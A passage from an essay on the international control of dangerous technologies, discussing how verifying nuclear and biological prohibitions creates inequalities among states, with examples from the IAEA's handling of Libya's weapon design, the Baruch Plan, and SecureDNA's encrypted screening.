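Letting the tacit skills fade would narrow this lead only slowly. In the meantime, the states with experience could accept closer inspection than the rest. Every state would face the same prohibitions, but the rule would deliberately place heavier burdens on some, this time the states with the advantage.

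Enforcement creates a further inequality, because inspectors must know enough to recognise forbidden work. When Libya surrendered a nuclear weapon design in early 2004, the IAEA had only staff from nuclear-weapon states examine it, and the documents then went to the United States under seal. The agency had to divide its staff this way because an inspector from Brazil or Indonesia would have learned something that the NPT forbids those countries to acquire.

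The planners of 1946 faced the same problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the challenge of those years as preventing destructive uses of atomic energy while sharing its benefits broadly. Under the Baruch Plan, only the international authority would have done research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to detect anyone else's. The authority would have kept learning how to make the bomb even though no state had one, and its scientists would eventually have taken that knowledge back to their own countries.

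Enforcers can sometimes do their job without seeing the secret. SecureDNA, a screening system that Kevin Esvelt helped create, compares orders for synthetic DNA with a list of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted, so the manufacturer can refuse an order without reading the list. This greatly reduces the number of people who need the knowledge. But a few specialists still have to compile the list, and a customer whose order is refused needs someone who can check whether the refusal was a mistake. If all the specialists come from the countries that had the knowledge first, other countries will have to trust them about what is on the list.
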